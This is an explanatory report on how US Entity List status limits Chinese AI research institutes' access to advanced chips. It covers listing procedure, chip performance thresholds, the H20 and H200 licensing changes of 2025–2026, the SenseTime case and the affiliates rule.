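# How Entity List status constrains Chinese research institutes' access to AI compute

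## The Entity List and the Chinese AI institutes on it

The Entity List is a US register of foreign companies, universities, laboratories and individuals to whom nobody may send goods, software or technology under US export jurisdiction without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list as a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use items. The list began in 1997 as a warning to exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to cover any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). Listing restricts supply to an entity but does not freeze its assets, and an American company may still buy from a listed laboratory.

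Several Chinese institutes that train large AI models are on the list, including Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Training such models takes many accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, and American companies design most of the best ones. Listing restricts the institutes' access to these chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to anyone in China, listed or not. The practical effect of listing is therefore whatever it adds to the restrictions every Chinese buyer already faces.

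### Getting on the list and getting off it

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs it, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy are also members, and Treasury joins where appropriate. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add an entry, but removing or changing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep an institute on the list even if all the others want it removed. CustomsMobile's mirror of the supplement had the same wording in August 2026.

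To list an organisation, the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved in activities contrary to US interests, is involved in them now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022), for example, added PXW Semiconductor Manufactory, a Shenzhen chipmaker, because it might divert goods to another listed party, although the bureau did not allege that it had already done so.

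The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives its reasons in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, usually in a few sentences and often for a whole group of organisations. It does not publish most of the evidence. In 2015, BIS explained in writing about removals that the committee weighs public and non-public material, some of it classified, and that the agency could not publish the details for national security reasons. Outsiders can therefore read the US government's allegations against an institute but can seldom check them.

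Targets get no warning either. BIS argued in the same 2015 rule that advance notice would let them rush purchases through or set up new aliases and addresses. A short grace period covers goods in transit. BAAI's listing took effect on 25 March 2025, three days before its publication in the Federal Register. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) allowed shipments already on their way that day to go ahead on the old terms until 24 April.

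Under the EAR, a listed organisation can ask the committee in writing to remove or modify its entry. The committee also reviews the list once a year, and any member agency can propose a change at any time, according to guidance to exporters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Requests sometimes succeed. In 2015 the committee removed SATCO GmbH, a supposed company in Bremen, after an unrelated firm of the same name complained that the listing was harming it. No company of that name legally existed in Bremen, and BIS had no evidence that the procurement ring behind the original listing still used the name. An institute listed for defence work has a harder case to make, because it must persuade the Defense Department as well as the other member agencies.

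### The parts of an entry

BAAI's entry begins with its name, four aliases (including "Zhiyuan", its Chinese short name) and two addresses in Beijing's Haidian District. Suppliers screen their customers against these details, and BIS adds to them as it learns more. The 2015 entry for the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the Chinese military's science and engineering university, had one address. *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)*, a profile compiled from US and other screening lists, showed eight addresses and four aliases in April 2026.

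The licence requirement, which follows the name in each entry, sets which goods need a licence. For all the institutes discussed here it is now "all items subject to the EAR", the widest setting. This includes even EAR99 items, the residual class of ordinary goods that the US control list does not describe individually and that usually need no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List* page gives the same example and adds that the list's requirements apply in addition to any others in the EAR. Some entries used to be narrower. After its listing in 2001, Northwestern Polytechnical University, an aerospace and defence university in Xi'an, could still receive EAR99 goods and some other low-level items without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) ended this for the university and eleven other Chinese entities to stop certain encryption products in that class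 from reaching them.

The review policy determines how officials treat a supplier's application. Under case-by-case review, they judge each sale on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant can overcome the presumption, and a policy of denial is stricter still. In the March 2025 rule, BIS applied a presumption of denial to BAAI and a policy of denial to six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. A single entry can also combine policies. The 2022 entry for Yitu, a Chinese AI company, provides for case-by-case review of items needed to detect and treat infectious disease and a presumption of denial for nearly everything else.

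Some entries also carry a numbered footnote. Footnote 4, the most important for computing, brings more foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction when they are bound for the listed entity.

Listing also removes most licence exceptions, which are standing permissions that let suppliers ship certain items without applying for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) withdrew all licence exceptions for four of the national supercomputing centres.

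### Exports, reexports and transfers

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. Suppose a dealer ships a server of AI chips from California to Singapore (an export), a Singaporean firm sends it to a distributor in Shanghai (a reexport), and the distributor sells it to BAAI in Beijing (an in-country transfer). The last step needs a licence because BAAI is listed, even though the server stays in China and both parties are Chinese.

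The Entity List's restrictions apply only to items "subject to the EAR". These include any item in the United States and any item of US origin, wherever it is now. A foreign-made item is also subject to the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 25 per cent by value for goods going to China, or if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment to produce it. An item keeps this status when it changes hands. US law does not stop a listed institute from buying a chip that is not subject to the EAR.

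A licence requirement can apply even when the listed institute is not the buyer. BIS specified in its 2015 rule that the requirement covers any transaction in which a listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee or the end user. If a friendly company orders machines for a listed laboratory to use, the requirement still applies because the laboratory is the end user.

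### The institutes

The institutes and universities below matter for AI because they train models or because they run or design large computers. Each date is when the listing took effect.

| Institute | Listed | Stated reason | Review policy | Footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 14 May 2001 | None specific to the university; BIS applied its standard for missile end uses | Case by case, with denial of any material contribution to missile proliferation (as set in 2001) | Since October 2022 |
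| National University of Defense Technology | 18 February 2015 | Used US processors to build supercomputers believed to serve nuclear explosive activities | Case by case in 2015; presumption of denial by April 2026 | Since October 2022 |
| National supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | 18 February 2015 | Housed those supercomputers | Case by case (as set in 2015) | Since October 2022 |
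| National supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | 8 April 2021 | Bought US items for activities supporting China's military actors, military modernisation or weapons of mass destruction programmes | Presumption of denial | Since October 2022 |
| Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 16 December 2022 | Acquired or tried to acquire US items in support of military modernisation | Presumption of denial | From the start |
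| Peng Cheng Laboratory | 6 January 2025 | As above, with ties to hypersonic weapons and weapons modelling | Presumption of denial | No |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 25 March 2025 | As above, by developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes | Presumption of denial | From the start |

The reasons for listing Chinese institutes have shifted from particular weapons towards computing itself. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, added Beihang University in Beijing and Northwestern Polytechnical in its *Entity List* (2001) because of concerns about missiles. In 2015 the agency's concern was nuclear and involved NUDT, which had built the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers with American processors and boards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) revised NUDT's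 entry and named it as one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers, which can perform a billion billion operations a second. By October 2022 BIS was describing AI directly as a tool for military decision-making, weapons design and surveillance. It gave footnote 4 to 28 organisations already on the list, including the Harbin and Beijing institutes of technology and AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek.

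The reasons given for listings by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) vary in how much they show about an individual institute. BIS collectively described the Institute of Computing Technology and 20 other organisations, many of them branches of the chip designer Cambricon, as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips. Peng Cheng Laboratory shares its reason with six others, including two optics institutes and a maker of optical instruments. For these seven, BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) cited hypersonic weapons, software for modelling weapons damage and support for military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian research to military needs. It did not mention AI or specify which of the seven had done what, and BIS had used almost the same wording in December 2022 for seven quite different organisations. BAAI's reason is far more specific, since BIS gave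 it only for BAAI and one associated company. BAAI has said the decision has no factual basis and called for its withdrawal.

The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018. *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says the laboratory pools researchers, money and very large computers for others to use. Its "Cloud Brain" cluster has helped Huawei and Baidu train language models. The profile also reports that the laboratory hosts a cyber range, a simulated network for security exercises, where the Chinese military is believed to practise offensive operations. Such practice would be closer to a military use of computing than anything in the published reason for the listing, but MERICS too presents it only as a belief.

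Peng Cheng Laboratory's 2025 entry did not include footnote 4, which BIS gave to every other institute in the table, either when it listed them or in October 2022. Adding the footnote later would modify the entry, which requires a unanimous committee vote.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also often come up in these discussions, but none of them appears in the rules behind the table. Any of them could still be listed, because BIS adds organisations through separate rules, often several times a year. Only the current list can confirm their status. The listing of one Academy institute does not extend to the Institute of Automation, because BIS has named the Academy's institutes one at a time. It added the Institute of Computing Technology in 2022 and the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics, and Physics in January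 2025.

### How much computing a training run takes

To judge what a lost supply of chips costs an institute, one needs a measure of chips and a measure of training. For chips, the EAR uses total processing performance (TPP): the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H200 accelerator can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

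TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

With 16-bit numbers the chip runs half as fast, and its TPP comes out the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, but this higher speed is not counted in TPP. TPP also does not measure memory or the links between chips, so two chips with equal TPP can differ a lot in how well they train a model.

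For training, a simple rule of thumb gives the total number of operations:

total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The 6 comes from what happens to each token. Running it through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the model afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text, the size of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, the sum is

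6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, now a common design, only the active parameters count. The rule covers a single successful run and excludes the experiments and failed attempts before it.

On the supply side,

delivered operations = number of chips × peak speed × MFU × time.

MFU, or model FLOPs utilisation, is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that a training run uses for useful work. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H200 has a 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion operations a second, so at an assumed MFU of 40 per cent, 1,000 of them deliver roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second and train the example model in about 25 days. If poor software or slow links cut the MFU to 20 per cent, the same machines need 49 days. With 1,000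 of Nvidia's older A100s, whose 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations a second, the run takes 78 days at 40 per cent MFU.

An institute that cannot get the best chips can therefore compensate by using more of the weaker ones, improving its software or training for longer. Each option has drawbacks. Using more chips, for example, takes more power and makes it harder to keep them all busy together. The formula does not include who owns the chips. The example needs about 25,000 H200-days of computing, and the resulting model is the same whether the institute bought the chips, rented them or already had them before it was listed.

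## Buying chips from abroad: what listing adds to the countrywide ban

A Chinese institute that wants to buy American AI chips from abroad faces the countrywide controls of October 2022, which restrict chips by type, as well as the Entity List, which restricts sales to named buyers. If the US government already refuses a chip to all Chinese buyers, being listed makes almost no difference. Listing matters for goods that an unlisted institute can still get, and which goods those are has changed several times since early 2025.

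### The countrywide chip controls

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 312 × 16 ≈ 5,000 and links that run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links, and sold them without a licence for about a year.

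BIS ended this in October 2023 by dropping the condition about links, so that every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop buyers from reaching the same total with many smaller chips, it also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It controlled data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 if their density was 1.6 or more, and those with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if their density was 3.2 or more. The rule also covered sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

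Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to stay just under these limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has an area of 814 square millimetres, so

TPP = 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

performance density = 2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9.

Export controls would have covered the H20 if its TPP had been only 30 points higher. But neither rule limited memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. This makes the H20 good at running finished models, because their speed often depends on how fast the chip can fetch the parameters. It is slow at training models. Training the 70-billion-parameter example, which takes about 25,000 H200-days, would take about 164,000 H20-days at the same MFU.

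When BIS added BAAI to the Entity List in March 2025, the listing did very little to reduce BAAI's access to Nvidia's A100, H100 and newer Blackwell chips. BIS already applied a presumption of denial to applications to send these chips to any buyer in China.

### Goods below the thresholds

A training cluster also needs host processors, memory, storage, network adapters and switches. Nearly all of these are far below the thresholds, and an American supplier can ship them to an unlisted Chinese institute for ordinary civilian use without a licence. The same supplier needs a licence to ship any of them to BAAI or Peng Cheng Laboratory. Listing can therefore complicate even a cluster built around Chinese accelerators if its designers want Intel or AMD host processors or American network cards.

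The same is true of weaker GPUs. When the October 2023 rule covered Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, the company made a less powerful version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The countrywide controls do not apply to this card because its TPP is below 4,800 and Nvidia does not market it for data centres. An unlisted university laboratory can put eight of them in a server and do useful research on small models, but a listed one needs a BIS licence to import them legally from the United States, and its application would face a presumption of denial.

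Licence exceptions slightly widen the gap between listed and unlisted institutes. The 2023 rule introduced an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which lets suppliers ship some mid-range chips and powerful gaming cards after giving the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice and a chance to object. A separate exception covers products with strong encryption, including many data-centre switches. BIS limited the use of most exceptions when it listed BAAI, so BAAI's suppliers generally have to apply for a licence even where an unlisted institute's suppliers would only have to send a notice.

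### How policy on the H20 changed in 2025

The H20 is a good test of how much listing limits an institute's access to chips, because within one year it was sold freely, then halted completely, then sold under licence.

At the start of 2025, any unlisted Chinese buyer could import Nvidia's H20 without a licence. Peng Cheng Laboratory lost that freedom on 6 January and BAAI on 25 March. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, to anyone in China. Unlisted buyers therefore kept their advantage for three months after Peng Cheng's listing and fifteen days after BAAI's. Licence-free access was valuable while it lasted, as Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April, before the new requirement stopped shipments. Nvidia then took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders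 it could no longer use.

From April to July, listed and unlisted institutes were in practice in the same position, since nobody was getting H20s legally. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences, and BIS began granting them in August. Nvidia and AMD, which had a similar chip for China, agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. Listing mattered again from then on, though less than one would expect from the licences alone. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, large orders did not arrive, partly for geopolitical reasons and partly because of Chinese competition, and H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter reported in November 2025. Beijing was discouraging purchases by then.

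### The rule of 15 January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS set the licensing terms in a rule that took effect on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026). Exports still required a licence, but for chips under two ceilings BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided the supplier makes a series of certifications. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year.

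To qualify for the new route, a chip must have a TPP of less than 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, of less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. A Blackwell B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second, exceeds both limits. The older A100 and H100 are under both, and they also qualify if they were still commercially available in the United States when the rule came out.

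The route covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Reexports from a third country, transfers within China, and sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere remain under a presumption of denial. A distributor in Singapore cannot use the route to supply an institute in Beijing, and a Chinese company that receives licensed H200s cannot easily resell them within China, even to an unlisted buyer.

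The supplier must then certify the chip's specifications and how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States. It must also show that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.

BIS also limits volume. The preamble states the limit in units, so that shipments of a product to China and Macau may be no more than 50 per cent of its shipments to customers in the United States. The regulation itself applies the 50 per cent to aggregate TPP, counted from the product's first American sale to the date of the application. The two measures give the same result for a single unchanged product, but they could differ if a supplier counted stronger and weaker versions of a chip together. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, or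 about 7.9 billion TPP. Under either measure the limit covers the whole country, so Chinese buyers of the same chip compete for one allowance. The limit would allow almost no H20 shipments, because Nvidia made that chip for China and its American sales are negligible.

The next certification is the one that excludes listed institutes. The supplier must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no party to the transaction is subject to section 744.11 of the EAR. That section contains the Entity List's licence requirement, and BAAI's entry cites it. The supplier must also confirm that no party subject to section 744.11 will get remote access to the chips.

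To support this last promise, the supplier must give BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures (its checks on who its own customers are). The supplier must also list the intended remote users who are in China or six other countries, or who belong to groups based there. If the buyer is a Chinese cloud company, the list will include nearly every customer that will rent the chips.

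A buyer that rents out computing must also accept restrictions on models. It may not transfer the weights (trained parameters) of a model trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. It also may not give a listed party remote access, directly or indirectly, to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities". Read literally, this would stop a cloud company from letting BAAI query a model the company had trained on licensed H200s, even if BAAI never used the chips. The condition on weights also seems hard to reconcile with publishing a model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. BIS did not discuss either consequence in the rule.

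Finally, the supplier describes the physical security at the buyer's site and has an independent laboratory test every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a sample from each batch.

Even a complete application guarantees nothing. BIS and the other reviewing agencies still decide each one on its merits.

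### The same order from two institutes

Suppose that an unlisted institute in Beijing orders 1,000 H200s. Nvidia compares the chip with the ceilings:

TPP: 15,800 < 21,000

memory bandwidth: 4,800 < 6,500 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia confirms that American supply is sufficient and that there is room under the 50 per cent limit. It can also make the certification about end users, because the institute is not on the Entity List and has no military role. The institute describes its security and names any outside users. BIS reviews the application case by case. If it approves, the laboratory tests the batch and the chips can then be exported.

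If BAAI places the same order, the chip, the American supply and the room under the limit are unchanged, but Nvidia cannot truthfully certify that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List. Without that certification, the application goes back to the countrywide presumption of denial, and BAAI's own entry carries a second one. Sending the chips to an unlisted partner would not help if BAAI were the real end user. An unlisted cloud company also could not buy them under the January terms and rent them to BAAI, because the promise about remote access rules that out. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a separate US rule of November 2026 that deals with data centres outside China.

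How well the bar works depends heavily on the Chinese buyers' own checks. The rule in the Federal Register provides for BIS to confirm the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate. But Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after private interviews in early December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel did not know of any checks on H200s after shipment to China (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027*, 2026). This is a politician's account of a closed session and concerns what one executive knew, so it does not rule out checks by BIS. A supplier that does no checks after delivery would, however, be unlikely to notice a listed institute logging in.

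### Licences and deliveries

BIS has licensed far more chips than Nvidia and AMD are known to have delivered. On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about 26 per cent (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The approved total includes both Nvidia and AMD chips, so it is an upper limit on the number of H200s approved.

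The approvals, which date from December 2025 to May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, which is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself create an export licence requirement. Commerce was thus willing to license large sales to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, but an Entity List entry would have made them ineligible for this route.

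Political pressure may have helped the applications. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Deliveries started late. The released entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026), so the number of chips that arrived cannot be determined from them. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

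Many licensed chips may have been meant to stay outside mainland China anyway. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That figure is lower than the 150,000 for Tencent in the committee's records. The location restriction could still fit the January rule if the chips stayed in Hong Kong, which the EAR treats as part of China.

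Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the chip generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s at an assumed price of $25,000 each, or fewer than 40,000 at the price listed in a Chinese university tender in October, 437,350 yuan (more than $60,000). These bounds are rough because the sales may have included other Hopper products or complete systems. The 20,000 chips reported in August are probably part of the same total.

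EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gave a much larger estimate of 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong. If the quarter's sales had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, which is implausibly cheap. The estimate deserves little weight without some other explanation of who paid for the chips. The better evidence supports at most tens of thousands of H200s, perhaps 100,000, delivered by early December 2026.

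Nvidia has left China out of its forecasts before and sold there anyway. In August 2026 it assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China for the following quarter, but the $2.4 billion came in that quarter. In November, however, Kress also said that shipments had stopped.

### Item by item

The table below shows the rules in early December 2026 for goods shipped directly from the United States. The last column applies to an institute listed on the same terms as BAAI.

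| Item | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Unlisted institute | Listed institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Licence; presumption of denial | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Licence; case by case with the January certifications | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | As for the H200, if still on sale in the United States in January 2026 | Licence; presumption of denial |
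| Nvidia H20 | About 2,370 | 4,000 | Licence since April 2025; BIS has granted some | Licence; presumption of denial |
| RTX 4090 D gaming GPU | About 4,700 | About 1,000 | Usually no licence | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Server processor | Far below the thresholds | Not relevant | Usually no licence | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Network switch | Not relevant | Not relevant | Usually no licence, or an encryption exception | Licence; presumption of denial |

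An unlisted buyer can still face restrictions on how it uses the goods. A supplier needs a licence for many ordinary electronic products if it knows they are for a Chinese military end user. Another countrywide rule covers low-level chips and computers destined for a supercomputer in China. The EAR defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within about 1,200 cubic metres. (A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.) An H20 reaches about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,500 of them in that space would meet the 32-bit threshold, as would about 2,700 RTX 4090 D cards. A supplier that knew of such a project would need a licence even for the server processors.

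### Is listing redundant for AI compute?

There is a good case that listing hardly affects an institute's computing power. The best accelerators are out of reach for every Chinese buyer. A B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H200, and BIS treats applications for it the same way whether the customer is BAAI or an unlisted start-up. Very large clusters of weaker chips can come under the supercomputer rule regardless of who owns them. Listing does add restrictions on products such as processors, switches and ordinary servers, but these have Chinese substitutes, and no institute's training plans depend on a particular American switch. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, so an unlisted institute that applied for it in December 2026 might get a licence and still receive no chips.

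The H200 route is nevertheless the main counterexample, because it worked for unlisted buyers for part of 2026. Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 chips, enough to train the 70-billion-parameter example in about two and a half days. An unlisted institute without its own licence could have rented time on those machines if the owner had named it to BIS as a remote user. With a tenth of one company's chips, it could have finished the same training run in 25 days. Under the terms of the licences, BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory could neither buy the chips nor rent time on them.

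The amounts were modest for a country of China's size but large for a research institute. Listing also puts an institute at a greater disadvantage when Washington lets other Chinese buyers import more, so its effect can't be judged from a single month. While unlisted buyers could import H20s freely, listing cut an institute off from a market worth billions of dollars a quarter. After the US stopped those sales to everyone in April 2025, listing made almost no difference. It became a serious disadvantage again once BIS started to license the H200.

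Nvidia could resume shipments, and BIS has already approved many more chips than appear to have arrived. Unlisted buyers would benefit if shipments resumed, but a listed institute would first have to persuade the End-User Review Committee to change its entry, or persuade BIS to grant a license despite the presumption of denial. Some listed universities have instead obtained H200s outside the rules by buying them inside China.

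## Which organisations a listing covers

Suppliers screen customers by name, but Chinese research institutes also own companies, share laboratories with universities and employ professors who hold posts elsewhere. A supplier must therefore decide whether an order from one of these partners counts as an order from the listed institute. Usually it does not, unless the goods are really for the institute. For six weeks in autumn 2025, BIS's affiliates rule extended the listings to companies that listed parties owned, but BIS then suspended the rule under a trade truce with China.

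### Branches, subsidiaries and partners

BIS explained its older standard in the Federal Register (2025) when it introduced the affiliates rule. That standard applies again during the suspension. A listing covers the named organisation and any related body in the same country that is not "legally distinct" from it, such as a branch operating under another name. It does not cover a legally distinct subsidiary, unless BIS lists the subsidiary too, or a sales office abroad. In BIS's example, a supplier to the Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company needs a licence only if BIS has listed the office separately or there is information that the goods are for the Chinese company.

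A university's listing thus covers its departments. BAAI's listing does not cover a company it sets up to sell software, a spin-off founded by former BAAI researchers, a university that works with BAAI, or a government that funds it. Likewise, a spin-off's listing does not cover the university it grew out of. In January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu, an AI company that grew out of Tsinghua University, but did not list the university. The standard is harder to apply if BIS lists a laboratory with no legal personality of its own, because the laboratory is then not distinct from its host university. A supplier to the host would be wise to ask BIS first.

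BIS has mostly closed these gaps by listing organisations individually. For example, it added the six Inspur subsidiaries two years after listing their parent group.

When BIS listed 28 Chinese organisations in October 2019, the law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) advised exporters to check that an unlisted affiliate was not acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed one. (An independent reseller may supply a listed institute without being its affiliate at all.)

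The aliases in an entry are other names for the same organisation, though BIS sometimes gets them wrong. On 10 November 2025, BIS removed six names connected with the American distributor Arrow Electronics from the entry of an unrelated Hong Kong firm, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). Until then, a supplier screening for those names could have refused the wrong customer.

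Giving BAAI's address in Haidian does not by itself make an unlisted company listed, but the supplier should find out whether the goods are for BAAI. A few entries give only an address, with no organisation's name, and a supplier needs a licence to deal with anyone operating there. BIS has linked such addresses to corporate secretarial services and logistics companies with a lot of diversion. The entries for the institutes discussed here all name an organisation.

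### SenseTime

The best-documented example of a narrow listing is SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for facial recognition. BIS listed it as "Sense Time" in October 2019 over its alleged role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In June 2020 BIS changed the main name to "Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd.", which is one company in a large group, and kept "Sense Time" as an alias (Federal Register, 2020).

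In August 2021, SenseTime told investors in a draft prospectus for a Hong Kong share sale that BIS had listed "one of our subsidiaries". According to Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction*, the company relied on an opinion from the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed that the restrictions did not apply to the rest of the group. The group also had operating companies in Shenzhen, Chengdu, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) quotes SenseTime's statement in the prospectus that the listing had not had "any material adverse impact" on its business.

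The question mattered for computing power. SenseTime was building a data centre in Shanghai with a planned capacity of 3.74 exaFLOPs, or 3.74 billion billion operations a second, which would bring its total to 4.91. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, the new centre alone would equal about 12,000 Nvidia A100s:

3.74 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (312 × 10¹²) ≈ 12,000.

The countrywide chip controls were more than a year away. On SenseTime's reading, any unlisted company in the group could have bought such chips from the United States without a licence, as long as Beijing SenseTime was not the real end user.

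Commerce may not have meant the listing to be so narrow. The entry still included "Sense Time", the name of the whole group, and Bloomberg could not establish whether the department had intended the company's interpretation. When Axios asked about that interpretation, Commerce neither accepted nor rejected it. The legal distinction also divided a single business between listed and unlisted companies. Beijing SenseTime owned 68 of the 100 patents that the group considered material. The copyright notice on the group's website named Beijing SenseTime in July 2021, but Shanghai SenseTime by the day of the filing.

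SenseTime had an interest in reassuring investors, but its reading fits the standard that BIS described four years later, under which a listing did not cover legally distinct affiliates.

### The affiliates rule

BIS published the affiliates rule on 30 September 2025, effective 29 September. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties directly or indirectly owned a stake of 50 per cent or more. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

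The stakes of several listed owners count together. In BIS's own example, listed Company A owns 35 per cent of Company C and listed Company B owns 15 per cent:

35 + 15 = 50 per cent.

Company C is therefore under the same restrictions as its owners. If C owns half of Company D, D is also restricted, although A and B together indirectly own only 25 per cent of it (half of 50). Suppliers apply the test at each step of the chain and do not multiply the percentages.

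Where the owners' entries differ, the strictest terms apply. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rules for listed parties in the same way. Suppose Peng Cheng Laboratory owned 35 per cent of a chip design company and BAAI owned 15 per cent. The footnote 4 rule would apply to the company because of BAAI's stake, even though Peng Cheng's entry has no such footnote.

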